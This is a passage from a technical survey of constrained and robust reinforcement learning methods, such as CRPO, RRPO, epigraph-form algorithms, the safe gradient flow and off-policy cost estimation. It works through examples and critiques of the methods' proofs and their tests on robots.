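Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a Lagrangian method on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot). Each task had two cost limits, both methods used TRPO for their policy steps, and the results were averages over ten seeds. CRPO brought the costs under their limits sooner and then kept them almost exactly at the limits. The Lagrangian method also ended within the limits, but it over- or under-enforced them during training and earned less reward. Its best multiplier step size was 0.005 on one task and 0.0005 on the other.

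The baseline was a plain Lagrangian method without PID control, whose multiplier started at zero, so the comparison shows CRPO's advantage over the slowest kind of multiplier. Xu and colleagues report that tolerances from 0.5 to 10 gave nearly identical learning curves on Acrobot. That result is hard to rely on elsewhere, because a tolerance of 10 lets a policy's cost stay 10 above its limit indefinitely.

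### When the dynamics are uncertain

A robot can stay within its cost limit in a simulator but exceed it on a real floor with less grip. A robust constrained MDP replaces the single environment with a set of possible ones. J(π) becomes the policy's lowest return across the set, and J_C(π) becomes its highest cost. The set covers uncertainty about how actions change the state, but not errors in what the robot observes. Most algorithms assume a rectangular set, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Dynamic programming can then find the worst case for one reward or cost at a time.

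The earlier proof of a zero duality gap fails here because the worst environment depends on the policy. Even for a single policy, the worst environment for the reward may differ from the worst environment for the cost.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example with two states, which could stand for working and charging. The agent earns 1 for each step at work and must spend a minimum discounted time charging. At work, it tries to go and charge with probability x, and the attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of charging, it returns to work. A success rate of 0.75 is the worst case for the reward, because charging interrupts work, while 0.25 is the worst case for the charging requirement.

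With γ = 0.5 and a required charging total of 0.1, their formulas give the values below. The last column is the Lagrangian at λ ≈ 2.45, where the dual function D is lowest.

| x | Worst-case return | Worst-case charging | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The best feasible policy has x = 0.42, but no λ makes it the maximiser. Below 2.45 the Lagrangian favours never charging, which breaks the requirement, and above 2.45 it favours trying to charge at every opportunity, which sacrifices 0.27 of the return. In the two-route example, the right mixture at least tied with the alternatives. The duality gap here is only about 0.03, so a small gap can still go with a poor choice of policy. (Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a required total of 1, which no policy in their example can reach, so their own figure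 for its size is not valid.)

A different definition of the policy restores duality. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024) let the agent draw one policy at the start and keep to it, and they score this mixture by averaging its members' worst-case values. Drawing x = 1 with probability 0.45 and x = 0 otherwise then meets the requirement with a return of 1.755, exactly the dual value. However, the requirement holds only on average over the draws, and the agent never charges in 55% of them.

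Ma and colleagues note that a positive gap does not prove that every Lagrangian method fails. But Lagrangian methods can face a second difficulty even at the correct λ. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two environments, one the worst case for the objective and the other the worst case for the constraint. The two gradients cancel at a bad policy, and gradient steps stay trapped near it. At γ = 0.99, the trapped policy's Lagrangian value is worse than the best by at least 18.6, where the total cost can be at most 100.

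### Rectified robust policy optimization

Ma and colleagues' answer is a robust version of CRPO called RRPO. It estimates worst-case values and adds a floor d_0 on the return, taken from an earlier policy. Three cases follow:

- If a constraint fails by more than the tolerance, RRPO takes a step to repair it.
- If the constraints pass but the return is below d_0 by more than the tolerance, it takes a reward step.
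- If everything passes, it records the policy and sets d_0 to that policy's return.

The published pseudocode doesn't update the policy in the last case, so the same policy would pass again at the next iteration and training would stall. A working implementation presumably takes a reward step there too. RRPO avoids CRPO's random draw by returning the best policy it has recorded. In an ablation on a simulated running robot, a robust CRPO with the random draw had a much higher variance in reward.

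The theorem for RRPO bounds both the loss of return and the constraint violation by a term proportional to 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest total variation distance between the transition probabilities of any two environments in the set. The second term does not shrink with longer training. It may also be large, because one step of the proof multiplies the distance between two environments' state distributions by 2/(1 − γ)², which is 20,000 at γ = 0.99.

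An earlier version of the theorem lacked the term in c, which Ma and colleagues added after reviewers found an error. They also concede that ordinary CRPO, trained in a single environment from the set, should have a bound of the same form. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer RRPO to CRPO, so the case for RRPO depends on experiments.

CRPO and RRPO were trained in a small gridworld without slipping, then tested on slippery floors. CRPO had learned the shortest path, which risked violations when the agent slipped, while RRPO had learned a longer, safer one. On a task where a car climbs a hill under a speed limit, RRPO had a much lower cost when gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.003. On the running robot, it also got more reward than a robust Lagrangian method within an energy limit. Each test used one specific disturbance, not the worst case over a set of them.

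### Epigraph-form methods

The epigraph form turns the objective into another constraint. The algorithm sets a target y for the return and asks whether any policy can reach it within the cost limit. It does so by minimising

max{y − J(π), J_C(π) − d},

the larger of the shortfall and the excess cost. If the minimum is zero or less, the target is achievable and the algorithm raises y. Otherwise it lowers y. In the charging example, 1.5 is achievable and 1.75 is not, and further halving of the interval closes in on 1.727, at the policy that no multiplier could select.

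Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues built EpiRC-PGS on this idea. For each target, it repeatedly takes a gradient step on whichever quantity is furthest from its requirement, much as CRPO does, so it never adds conflicting gradients together. In their tests with five constraints, it quickly found feasible policies with good objective values, while the Lagrangian baselines failed to find feasible ones in some settings.

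An erratum has withdrawn the original claim that EpiRC-PGS always finds a near-optimal policy. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that avoiding the sum of gradients does not remove every trap. Its counterexample has three states and two possible environments. Gradient descent that starts from a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 stays near it, although another policy costs 0.1. Descent can get stuck in this way when several environments are equally bad for the current policy but require different changes to it. It works if the worst-case dynamics are always unique, which a penalty on the adversary's choices can ensure.

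They also prove that just deciding whether a robust constrained MDP has a feasible policy is NP-hard, even with a rectangular set, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. RRPO's theorem does not clearly conflict with this result, because its leftover error may be larger than the accuracy at which the problem becomes hard.

The search over y also takes a lot of computation, because each target needs its own training run, and one wrong decision based on a noisy estimate discards the half of the interval that contains the solution. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) raises both objections and proposes a primal method for average cost per step. In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) remove the search by minimising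 the larger of the scaled objective and the worst excess over a limit. With a suitable scale, the excess over a violated limit remains the larger term until the policy meets that limit, so their method, RNPG, is close to CRPO's switching.

On four small problems with γ = 0.9, RNPG took a quarter to half as long to run as EpiRC-PGS. On a Cartpole task with a neural network, RNPG was the only method tested that met the limit, and it earned more reward than a robust CRPO. Ganguly and colleagues also claim that, if the optimal policy has a known positive slack, RNPG reaches a feasible policy within ε of the optimum in about 1/ε² iterations. This is hard to reconcile with the later hardness result, because their analysis is meant to apply to any set whose worst case an algorithm can evaluate.

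## The safe gradient flow: keeping every policy within the limit

CRPO lowers cost only after a policy has exceeded the limit. The safe gradient flow adjusts each update before that happens, so the policy approaches the limit more and more slowly and then moves along it. If measurements are exact, the starting policy is within the limit and the steps are short enough, every policy in the run stays within the limit. With sampled measurements, the guarantee holds only with high probability and requires far more episodes than the experiments used.

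The method minimises V_0 = −J(π) subject to V_1 = J_C(π) − d ≤ 0. V_1 is negative when the constraint has slack and positive when the policy violates it.

### A flow that slows down near the limit

Ahmed Allibhoy and Jorge Cortés published the safe gradient flow in 2024 as a general method for constrained optimisation. A flow is gradient descent with infinitely short steps, so the parameters θ move continuously with some velocity ξ. Wang and Fazlyab (2025), in *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP*, give the velocity as the solution of

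minimise ½‖ξ + ∇V_0‖² subject to ∇V_1·ξ ≤ −αV_1.

The direction −∇V_0 raises the return fastest, and ξ is as close to it as the constraint allows. The cost changes at the rate ∇V_1·ξ. At α = 1, the cost can rise at a rate of up to 5 when the slack is 5, up to 0.5 when the slack is 0.5, and not at all at the limit. The slack can shrink exponentially, but it never becomes negative. After a violation, the cost has to fall, and the excess at time t is at most e^(−αt) times its initial value.

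With one constraint, the solution is

ξ = −(∇V_0 + u∇V_1), where u = [(αV_1 − ∇V_0·∇V_1)/‖∇V_1‖²]_+.

The number u is a multiplier that depends only on the current policy. In the two-parameter example used for CPO, u is 0.3 when the policy's cost is exactly 25, the same as CPO's multiplier at that cost.

### From a flow to separate updates

Training updates the policy in steps of finite length, so a policy that follows the flow can still leave the feasible set. Wang and Fazlyab illustrate the problem with a point that has to stay inside a disc of radius 1 while the objective pulls it downwards. At the rightmost point of the disc, the flow points straight down, along the tangent. The edge curves away from the tangent, so a step of any length leaves the disc. After a step of 0.1, the point is 1.005 from the centre. CPO's linear model of the cost has the same weakness.

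The moving balls method, which Auslender, Shefi and Teboulle published in 2010, allows for this curvature. It assumes a known constant L that limits how quickly the constraint's gradient can change. For a constraint g(x) ≤ 0, it accepts a step Δ only if

g(x) + ∇g(x)·Δ + (L/2)‖Δ‖² ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is an upper bound on g(x + Δ), so every accepted step is feasible. Completing the square shows that the accepted steps fill a ball with centre −∇g/L and radius √(‖∇g‖²/L² − 2g/L), both of which change with every iterate. In the disc example, L is 2, and restricting the step to the ball turns the direction inwards, from (0, −1) to about (−0.29, −0.71). A step size of 0.1 then ends 0.973 from the disc's centre, and a step size of 1 ends exactly on its edge.

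### The RL-SGF update

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two ideas in a method called RL-SGF. With Δ = θ_{k+1} − θ_k and a step size h, each update solves

minimise ∇V_0·Δ + ‖Δ‖²/(2h)

subject to αhV_1 + ∇V_1·Δ + ‖Δ‖²/(2h) ≤ 0.

Without the constraint, the solution would be the ordinary gradient step −h∇V_0. Completing the square in the objective shows that the constrained solution is the permitted step nearest to −h∇V_0.

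The first term in the constraint sets the fraction of the slack that one update may use, αh. The middle term, ∇V_1·Δ, is the linear prediction of the change in cost. The last term penalizes the length of the step to allow for curvature that this prediction misses.

The proof that the next policy is feasible takes only a few lines. Suppose the gradient of V_1 changes by at most L_1 per unit of distance. Then

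V_1(θ_{k+1}) ≤ V_1(θ_k) + ∇V_1·Δ + (L_1/2)‖Δ‖².

If h is at most 1/L_1, the last term is no larger than ‖Δ‖²/(2h). The constraint then gives

V_1(θ_{k+1}) ≤ (1 − αh)V_1(θ_k).

If αh is below 1 and π_k is feasible, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so π_{k+1} is feasible too. The same argument applies to every later update.

A problem with one parameter shows how much the method shortens the gradient step. Let h = 0.5, α = 1, V_1 = −0.2, ∇V_1 = 1 and ∇V_0 = −1, so that return and cost both rise with the parameter. The ordinary gradient step is 0.5, which would raise V_1 to 0.3 if the cost were linear. The constraint on the step Δ is −0.1 + Δ + Δ² ≤ 0, and the largest Δ that satisfies it is (−1 + √1.4)/2, or about 0.092. A purely linear model that used half the slack would allow a step of 0.1, so the allowance for curvature shortens the step by a further 0.008 or so. If the cost has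 the strongest curvature that h = 0.5 permits, L_1 = 2, the step of about 0.092 brings V_1 to exactly −0.1, leaving half the original slack.

The lemma in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that V_0 and V_1 are Lipschitz, meaning that their slopes are bounded, but the proof needs their gradients to be Lipschitz, meaning that the slopes change at a bounded rate. Suppose V_1 is −0.1 and flat at the current policy, but its slope rises smoothly to 1 just beyond it. With the same h, α and ∇V_0, the constraint permits a step of about 0.22, which raises V_1 to about 0.12. The next policy is therefore infeasible, even though the slope never exceeds 1 and the lemma's stated conditions hold. Later papers on the method state the condition correctly.

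The update also improves the return. Wang and Fazlyab prove that ∇V_0·ξ ≤ −‖ξ‖² at any feasible point for a closely related direction ξ = Δ/h, and the same algebra applies here. When h is below 1/L_0, where L_0 is the corresponding constant for V_0, each update therefore raises the return by at least h‖ξ‖²/2. Under a mild condition on the constraint's gradient, the updates stop only at a KKT point.

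### A multiplier recomputed at each update

RL-SGF has a simple formula for its update, because finding the nearest point in a ball is easy. Let A = ‖∇V_1‖² − 2αV_1. The permitted steps form a ball with centre −h∇V_1 and radius h√A. If the ordinary gradient step lies inside the ball, RL-SGF takes it. Otherwise the update is

Δ = −[h/(1 + u)] (∇V_0 + u∇V_1), where u = ‖∇V_1 − ∇V_0‖/√A − 1.

Mestres and colleagues point out that this is a Lagrangian policy step with multiplier u and step size h/(1 + u). Unlike a stored λ, u depends only on the current policy's slack and gradients. The table continues the one-parameter example, again with h = 0.5 and α = 1.

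| V_1 of π_k | Multiplier u | Step Δ | Highest possible V_1 of π_{k+1} |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.500 | −1.25 |
| −1 | 0.15 | 0.366 | −0.50 |
| −0.2 | 0.69 | 0.092 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.58 | −0.113 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | unbounded | −0.500 | 0.25 |

The multiplier becomes positive once the slack falls below 1.5, before any violation, much like a barrier's weight. Unlike a fixed logarithmic barrier, it does not make the policy settle short of the limit. Starting from V_1 = −0.2 with the gradients unchanged, successive steps of 0.092, 0.052 and 0.028 each roughly halve the slack.

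The constraint also lets the policy move away from the limit quickly. At V_1 = −0.2, the permitted steps range from −1.09 to 0.092, so the longest step away from the limit is about twelve times the longest step towards it. By contrast, C-TRPO's barrier slows movement in both directions.

When the excess is above 0.5 in this example, A is negative and no step satisfies the constraint. Implementations need a separate rule for such cases, as CPO does. A steeper cost gradient would allow recovery from a larger excess.

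A Lagrangian method that starts with λ = 0 would take the full step of 0.5 in every row. RL-SGF has no multiplier to initialise, but someone still has to choose α and h, and a safe h depends on a smoothness constant that is usually unknown. Mestres and colleagues' claim that RL-SGF removes the need for fine-tuning is therefore too strong.

### Finding a step size without the smoothness constant

Wang and Fazlyab's algorithm, safe sequential QCQP, avoids this constant by testing each step before accepting it. (A QCQP is an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and quadratic constraints, like the one in RL-SGF.) The algorithm first finds a direction u that satisfies

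∇g·u ≤ −αg − w‖u‖²

for every constraint g, where w is the weight of the curvature allowance. It then tries a step of length 1 along u and keeps shortening it until the new point satisfies all the constraints and lowers the objective enough.

The allowance w ensures that this search ends. In the disc example, the original flow's direction is tangent to the edge, so no step would pass. With a positive w, every step up to a fixed length passes, and for the constraints that length is the smaller of 1/α and 2w/L. The algorithm doesn't need to know L, but a w that is small relative to L forces short steps, while a large w turns the direction further away from the objective.

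Wang and Fazlyab therefore start w at 0.001 and raise it whenever the constraint's gradient changes faster than expected. They divide the change in the gradient between two successive iterates by twice the distance between the iterates, and keep the largest value so far.

In one simulated test, the algorithm planned paths for four cars around each other and three obstacles, a problem with 320 variables and 2,320 constraints. Every iterate satisfied all the constraints. A sequential quadratic programming solver, which uses linear models of the constraints and approximate second derivatives, lowered the objective faster but slightly violated constraints before it converged. Fewer than 10% of the constraints were close to binding at any iteration. A version of the algorithm that included mainly those constraints finished in 49 seconds instead of 187.

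The search is harder to use in reinforcement learning, where testing a candidate policy means running it. Testing a candidate path for the cars takes only computation because their equations are known. An algorithm could test the surrogate cost instead, as CPO's line search does, but it would lose the guarantee. The rule for w would transfer more easily because it needs only gradients at policies that have already run. But if the gradients are noisy, a short step would inflate the estimate, because the noise stays the same while the distance shrinks.

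### How many episodes a safe update needs

RL-SGF runs π_k for N episodes and estimates V_1 and both gradients from them. Let e be the largest error in the estimates of V_1 and its gradient. These errors can raise the next policy's V_1 above the bound in the proof by at most e(1 + ‖Δ‖). The next policy is therefore feasible if e is no larger than the margin

M = [(1 − αh)|V̂_1| + ½(1/h − L_1)‖Δ‖²] / (1 + ‖Δ‖),

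where V̂_1 is the estimate of V_1 and is zero or negative. The first part of the margin is the slack that the update leaves unused. The second is the part of the curvature allowance that exceeds the worst possible curvature, so a policy exactly at the limit can still have a positive margin if it has room to move along the limit. The margin vanishes as the policy approaches a KKT point on the limit.

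Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of bounded quantities, turns this margin into a number of episodes. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, give conditions that, with data from π_k alone, reduce to

N ≥ 2φ² log(2/p)/M² and N ≥ 2nψ² log(2n/p)/M².

Here φ bounds an episode's discounted cost, ψ bounds each component of its gradient estimate, and n is the number of parameters. If both conditions hold, the next policy is feasible with probability at least 1 − 2p. (The original RL-SGF paper left out the factor of 2 inside the logarithms.)

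For the Safety Gym robot at γ = 0.99, φ is about 100. With a discounted slack of 0.5, αh = 0.5 and a short step, M is about 0.25. At p = 0.01, the first condition requires about 1.7 million episodes for a single update. With 1,000 parameters and a policy whose log-probabilities have slopes of at most 1, ψ is about 10,000, and the second condition requires N to be about 4 × 10¹³.

A longer run increases these numbers only slightly. The chance of an infeasible policy in H updates is at most 2Hp, so p must shrink as H grows, but p appears only inside the logarithms. Near a KKT point on the limit, N grows roughly as 1/slack², compared with 1/slack⁴ for LB-SGD, because RL-SGF need not estimate the steep gradient of a logarithm.

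The guarantee can also hold when the current policy is slightly over the limit. If V̂_1 is positive but small, the spare curvature allowance can outweigh it, and the next policy is then feasible with the same probability. Larger violations take several updates to remove.

This argument has a technical gap. Hoeffding's inequality requires an error threshold fixed in advance, but M comes from the same episodes as the estimates. Mestres and colleagues suggest running more episodes until the condition holds, but checking repeatedly also changes the probability of an error. A later analysis of the method closes the gap by fixing the threshold before sampling.

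### Navigation tests

Mestres and colleagues tested RL-SGF on a simulated navigation task with five seeds. For a single integrator, a robot whose actions set its velocity directly, the shares of safe policies during training were as follows.

| Method | Safe policies |
|---|---|
| RL-SGF | 99.96% |
| CPO | 99.88% |
| Primal-dual training, one starting λ | 26.68% |
| Primal-dual training, another starting λ | 85.37% |

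RL-SGF and CPO differ by only 8 policies in 10,000, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of the curvature allowance, which CPO lacks. They do support computing the multiplier from the current policy, as both methods do. The two primal-dual results show that when the multiplier is stored instead, the outcome depends heavily on its starting value.

The off-policy paper's comparison was more favourable to the flow. A robot had to reach a target in a square area with obstacles arranged like a simplified floor plan, and each method ran 1,500 updates with 100 episodes per update. The version of the flow that used only data from π_k performed better than CPO and stayed safe throughout training, or recovered when it started from an unsafe policy. However, CPO ran with a trust region of δ = 0.15, fifteen times its original setting, which may have made its surrogates less reliable.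 A version of the flow that also reused episodes from the preceding policy needed even fewer updates after Mestres and colleagues limited the weights on the older data.

The off-policy paper also generalises the flow. It places an adjustable weight β on the curvature allowance:

αV_1 + ∇V_1·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0.

Setting β = 0 gives the original safe gradient flow, and β = 1 gives RL-SGF. Mestres and colleagues call this the robust safe gradient flow because a positive β also compensates for errors in the estimates. The corresponding learning algorithm is RSGF-RL.

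### A bound on violations with biased estimates

The guarantees for RL-SGF assume estimates that are correct on average. PPO and similar algorithms accept some bias in exchange for less noise, for example by clipping the objective or using a learned prediction of future cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, November 2026) extended the analysis to biased estimates.

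Let e_V be the error in V_1 and e_g the error in its gradient. The earlier inequality becomes

V_1(θ_{k+1}) ≤ (1 − αh)V_1(θ_k) + αh e_V + e_g‖Δ‖ − ½(β/h − L_1)‖Δ‖².

The harm from a wrong gradient grows in proportion to the step length, but the spare curvature allowance grows with its square. A very long step is therefore safe from gradient error, and so is a very short one. At the worst length in between, the last two terms add up to h e_g²/[2(β − L_1h)]. Repeating the update gives a ceiling on the violation:

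c = e_V + e_g²/[2α(β − L_1h)].

If π_0 is feasible, V_1 stays at or below c throughout the run. If π_0 is infeasible, the violation after k updates is at most (1 − αh)^k times the initial violation, plus c. Both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − Kp over K updates, where p is the chance that the estimates at one update have larger errors than assumed. More episodes reduce the sampling error in c but not the bias. A designer who knew c could tighten the limit by c to keep every policy feasible under the original limit.

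With e_V = 0.5, e_g = 0.2, β = 1 and L_1h = 0.5, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from 0.54 to 0.9. A small α makes the policy approach the limit slowly, but it also weakens the correction after a violation, so gradient errors can accumulate for longer.

The 2026 analysis covers a wider range of constraints too. V_1 can be the expected value of any bounded function of a whole episode. For a limit q on the probability of a collision, that function is 1 − q for an episode with a collision and −q for one without. Its gradient is the average of

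[sum over t of ∇log π(a_t|s_t)] × (outcome of the episode − baseline),

where the baseline reduces noise without changing the average. This formula does not require costs to add up over time steps, but it gives every action in an episode credit or blame for the same yes-or-no outcome.

In the experiments, this signal tended to stall learning, possibly because it was so sparse. Mestres and colleagues instead gave each time step a cost, which is nearly 1 for an unsafe step and can be as low as −q divided by the number of steps for a safe one. Without discounting, an expected total cost of zero or less means that the expected number of unsafe steps is at most q, so the probability of any unsafe step is also at most q.

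Discounting weakens this link. The humanoid experiments used γ = 0.99, q = 0.1 and ten-second episodes of 500 steps, so an unsafe step at the end of an episode counts for less than 1% as much as one at the start. The theorem's upper limit on the probability of an unsafe episode rises from 0.1 to about 3, which gives no guarantee because a probability cannot exceed 1. Restoring the limit to 0.1 would require making the allowance for each safe step about thirty times smaller.

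### Tests on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues implemented RSGF-RL as a filter on PPO. At each update, PPO first trains the policy without the constraint. The filter treats the resulting change in parameters as the desired gradient step. If the change satisfies the flow's constraint, the filter keeps it. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted step, then halves that step up to four times if the KL divergence is too large. If no step satisfies the constraint, the filter moves the policy down the cost gradient and ignores the reward.

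They trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, on three tasks:

- walking with limits on the robot's height, tilt and balance
- squatting without lowering its base below 0.4 m
- crawling with its base and head no higher than 0.2 m

The main safety measure was the share of episodes with at least one violation, averaged over five seeds. In walking, RSGF-RL had substantially fewer violations than PPO, with comparable reward by the end. It also learned to squat and crawl within the height limits, while PPO violated them.

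On the squatting task, which compared more methods, RSGF-RL did better than CPO on both safety and reward, and it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian with very similar reward. PPO with a penalty for unsafe states did about as well as RSGF-RL on both measures, provided the penalty had the right weight. RSGF-RL's advantage over the penalty was therefore that it needed no search for this weight.

The second robot, a small Crazyflie drone, had to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The PPO baseline already included penalties for collisions and for entering a safety margin around obstacles. RSGF-RL kept the violation rate low throughout training and had a comparable task return, whereas PPO reached a higher return but was less safe. Stronger penalties made PPO's training unstable, though Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped.

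They then ran the final policies on the physical robots without further training. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The thousands of intermediate policies, which the method is meant to keep safe, ran only in simulation.

### Where the experiments depart from the theory

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of episodes and the step size. The number of episodes falls far short, because the squatting policy's network has more than 160,000 parameters. Even if each component of the gradient estimate were at most 1 in size, keeping the gradient error below 0.1 with p = 0.01 would require nearly 600 million independent episodes per update, while the experiment used 4,096 parallel simulations.

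Each simulation also ran for only 24 steps between updates, or about half a second of the robot's time. The cost estimate adds up costs only to the end of that segment, so it misses a fall that begins now and ends a second later. The learned prediction of cost, PPO's repeated optimiser steps and a missing discount factor in the gradient add further bias. Mestres and colleagues have no tight bounds on these biases, so nobody can calculate c for the trained robots.

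Two other assumptions fail in smaller ways. The crawling task lowered the height limit from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during training, but the theorem applies to a fixed constraint. The policies also drew actions from normal distributions, which are unbounded and so violate the conditions on the gradient. Cutting off extreme actions would fix this with little effect on behaviour.

The humanoid settings make the bound even less informative. With α = 0.00002 and h = 0.5, αh is 0.00001, so the theory guarantees only that an initial violation shrinks by about 6% over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting run, apart from the error term c. That term multiplies the squared gradient error by at least 25,000. In the earlier numerical example, lowering α to 0.00002 would raise the ceiling from 0.54 to about 2,000.

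With such a small α, one update can use at most a hundred-thousandth of the measured slack, so the filter rejects almost any PPO step that is predicted to increase cost. The humanoid's limit at each update was close to the estimated cost of its current policy, even when the fixed limit was further away. This may explain the low violation rates better than the theorem does.

The drone used h = 0.15 and α = 0.1, which is 5,000 times larger than the other robot's α. Mestres and colleagues report that the drone's settings needed little tuning, but the difference between the two α values suggests that α, like a penalty weight, depends on the task.

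## Combining cost measurements from several earlier policies

Measuring a dangerous policy's cost accurately requires running the policy many times. The Safety Gym robot's cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 30, so estimating the mean with a standard error of 1 takes 900 episodes. At an average cost of 20, the robot would spend 18,000 steps in hazards to measure a single policy, and the next update would make the estimate outdated. Reusing episodes from earlier policies reduces the need for new runs, and the methods that do this differ mainly in how they correct for changes in the policy.

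### A running average of local models

Successive convex approximation replaces a hard problem with a series of convex ones, each built from measurements at the latest iterate. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to CMDPs. Each update runs π_k, estimates its cost D_k and cost gradient g_k, and builds the model

m_k(θ) = D_k + g_k·(θ − θ_k) + τ‖θ − θ_k‖²,

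where τ is a positive constant. The algorithm then mixes this model into a running average:

M_k(θ) = (1 − ρ_k)M_{k−1}(θ) + ρ_k m_k(θ).

It models the negative of the return in the same way. It then finds the parameters that give the best modelled return subject to M_k(θ) ≤ d, and moves the policy's parameters a fraction η_k of the way towards them.

With ρ fixed at 0.1, the newest measurement has a weight of 0.1, and the measurement from ten updates earlier has a weight of about 0.035. If the policy barely changed, this averaging would cut the standard error of the robot's 30-episode estimate from 5.5 to about 1.3.

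A Lagrangian multiplier also accumulates old costs, but it keeps no record of how the policy has changed since. This method pairs each old cost with a slope, which it uses to estimate how later policy changes affected that cost. If an earlier policy had a cost of 30 and the slope implies that later changes lowered it by 8, that policy's model contributes 22 plus the quadratic term. All the models have the same curvature, so their average is also a simple quadratic, which the algorithm can store as one vector and two numbers however many policies it has run.

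If τ is large enough and the measurements are exact, each model is an upper bound on the true cost, as in the moving balls method. Yu and colleagues allow any positive τ and noisy estimates from as little as one episode, so M_k can also underestimate the true cost.

The averaged constraint may have no solution even when the original problem has one. Suppose the policy has one parameter, x is the distance from its current value, and the modelled cost is M_k = 30 − 4x + x². The lowest modelled cost is 26, at x = 2, which is still above a limit of 25. The algorithm then minimizes the modelled cost alone, without considering the return, so its target is x = 2. With η_k = 0.1, it moves to x = 0.2, where the modelled cost is about 29.2. This resembles CPO's recovery step, except that the policy moves only part of the way to the target.

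The proof requires both η_k and ρ_k to shrink, with η_k shrinking faster. The policy then changes slowly relative to the rate at which old measurements lose weight in the average, so the measurements that still have significant weight come from policies close to the current one. Yu and colleagues prove that if some subsequence of the iterates converges, its limit is a KKT point with probability one, provided that the limiting model of the constraint allows some slack. The theorem also requires either a feasible starting policy or a problem with no infeasible point where attempts to reduce the violation get stuck. It gives no convergence rate, and Yu and colleagues say that the algorithm does not guarantee safe exploration during training.

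### The linear-quadratic experiment

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a constrained linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The system had 15 state variables and 8 controls, so a linear policy had 120 parameters. The task was to minimise one cost while keeping another below a limit, and every run started from a policy that violated this limit.

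Over 50 repetitions, the method took an average of 604 updates to come within 0.02% of its best objective value, compared with 5,464 for an ordinary Lagrangian method. The two methods reached almost identical values, 30.694 and 30.699 respectively. The new method's standard deviation was 722 updates, more than its average, so some runs must have taken far longer than others.

The test was easier than most reinforcement learning problems because the algorithm used the known dynamics to calculate costs and gradients, and sampled only the starting state. Counting updates also leaves out the extra work of solving a constrained quadratic problem at each update. The step sizes only just met the proof's conditions, since η_k/ρ_k was k^(−1/12), which takes 4,096 updates to fall by half. In the run that Yu and colleagues plotted, the policy stayed infeasible for about 100 updates.

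Later versions store samples as well as averaged models. *Single-Loop Deep Actor-Critic for Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Liu and Lin, 2023) describes an earlier off-policy method of this kind, SCAOPO, and presents a successor, SLDAC, which adds critics, networks that learn to predict future reward and cost. SLDAC updates the critics only once or a few times per policy update and reuses observations from old policies. Both choices bias the gradient, but Wang and colleagues prove that the estimates become accurate in the limit and that a run from a feasible policy converges to a KKT point with probability one. One of their motivating problems is a mobile phone base station that must limit each user's average delay, where every measurement uses radio resources. As with Yu and colleagues' method, the theorem covers only the end of training and does not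 limit the cost of the policies used along the way.

### Reweighting whole episodes

Importance weighting can remove the bias from old episodes without waiting for the policy to settle. For an episode n that an earlier policy π_j generated, let C_n be its discounted cost and let

w_n = product over t of π_k(a_t|s_t) / π_j(a_t|s_t).

The estimate of J_C(π_k) is the average of w_n C_n, where episodes from π_k itself have a weight of 1. The weight is a ratio of episode probabilities, each a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. Because the ratio covers the whole episode, it corrects for the states the policy visits as well as its actions, unlike the single-action ratios in TRPO and PPO.

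In the earlier fork example, raising both probabilities from 0.1 to 0.6 gives a true cost of 36, but the surrogate gives 11. An old episode that went through the hazards has a cost of 100 and a weight of 6 × 6 = 36. Such episodes make up 1% of the old data, so the weighted average is 0.01 × 36 × 100 = 36, which equals the true cost.

Although the estimator is correct on average, a batch of 30 old episodes contains no such episode 74% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. If the batch contains exactly one, the estimate is 120, so the estimate from any single batch is almost useless.

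### How quickly the weights grow

Mestres and colleagues use these weights in the off-policy version of RSGF-RL to estimate both the cost and its gradient. Their variance bounds depend on the largest possible weight. If each action is 5% more likely under the new policy, the weight is 1.05^50, or about 11.5, after 50 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The bound grows exponentially with the product of the episode length and the distance between the two policies' parameters.

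Let N be the number of fresh episodes, N′ the number of old ones, and w the largest weight an old episode can have. In the safety theorem, the combined data count as

(N + N′)² / (N + w²N′)

fresh episodes. With 100 of each and w = 11.5, the result is 3. The guarantee would be far stronger if the algorithm threw the old episodes away. Adding them helps only if w is below √3, which over 50 steps allows each action's probability to rise by about 1.1%. Giving old episodes less weight in the average would avoid this loss, but the estimator counts every episode equally before reweighting.

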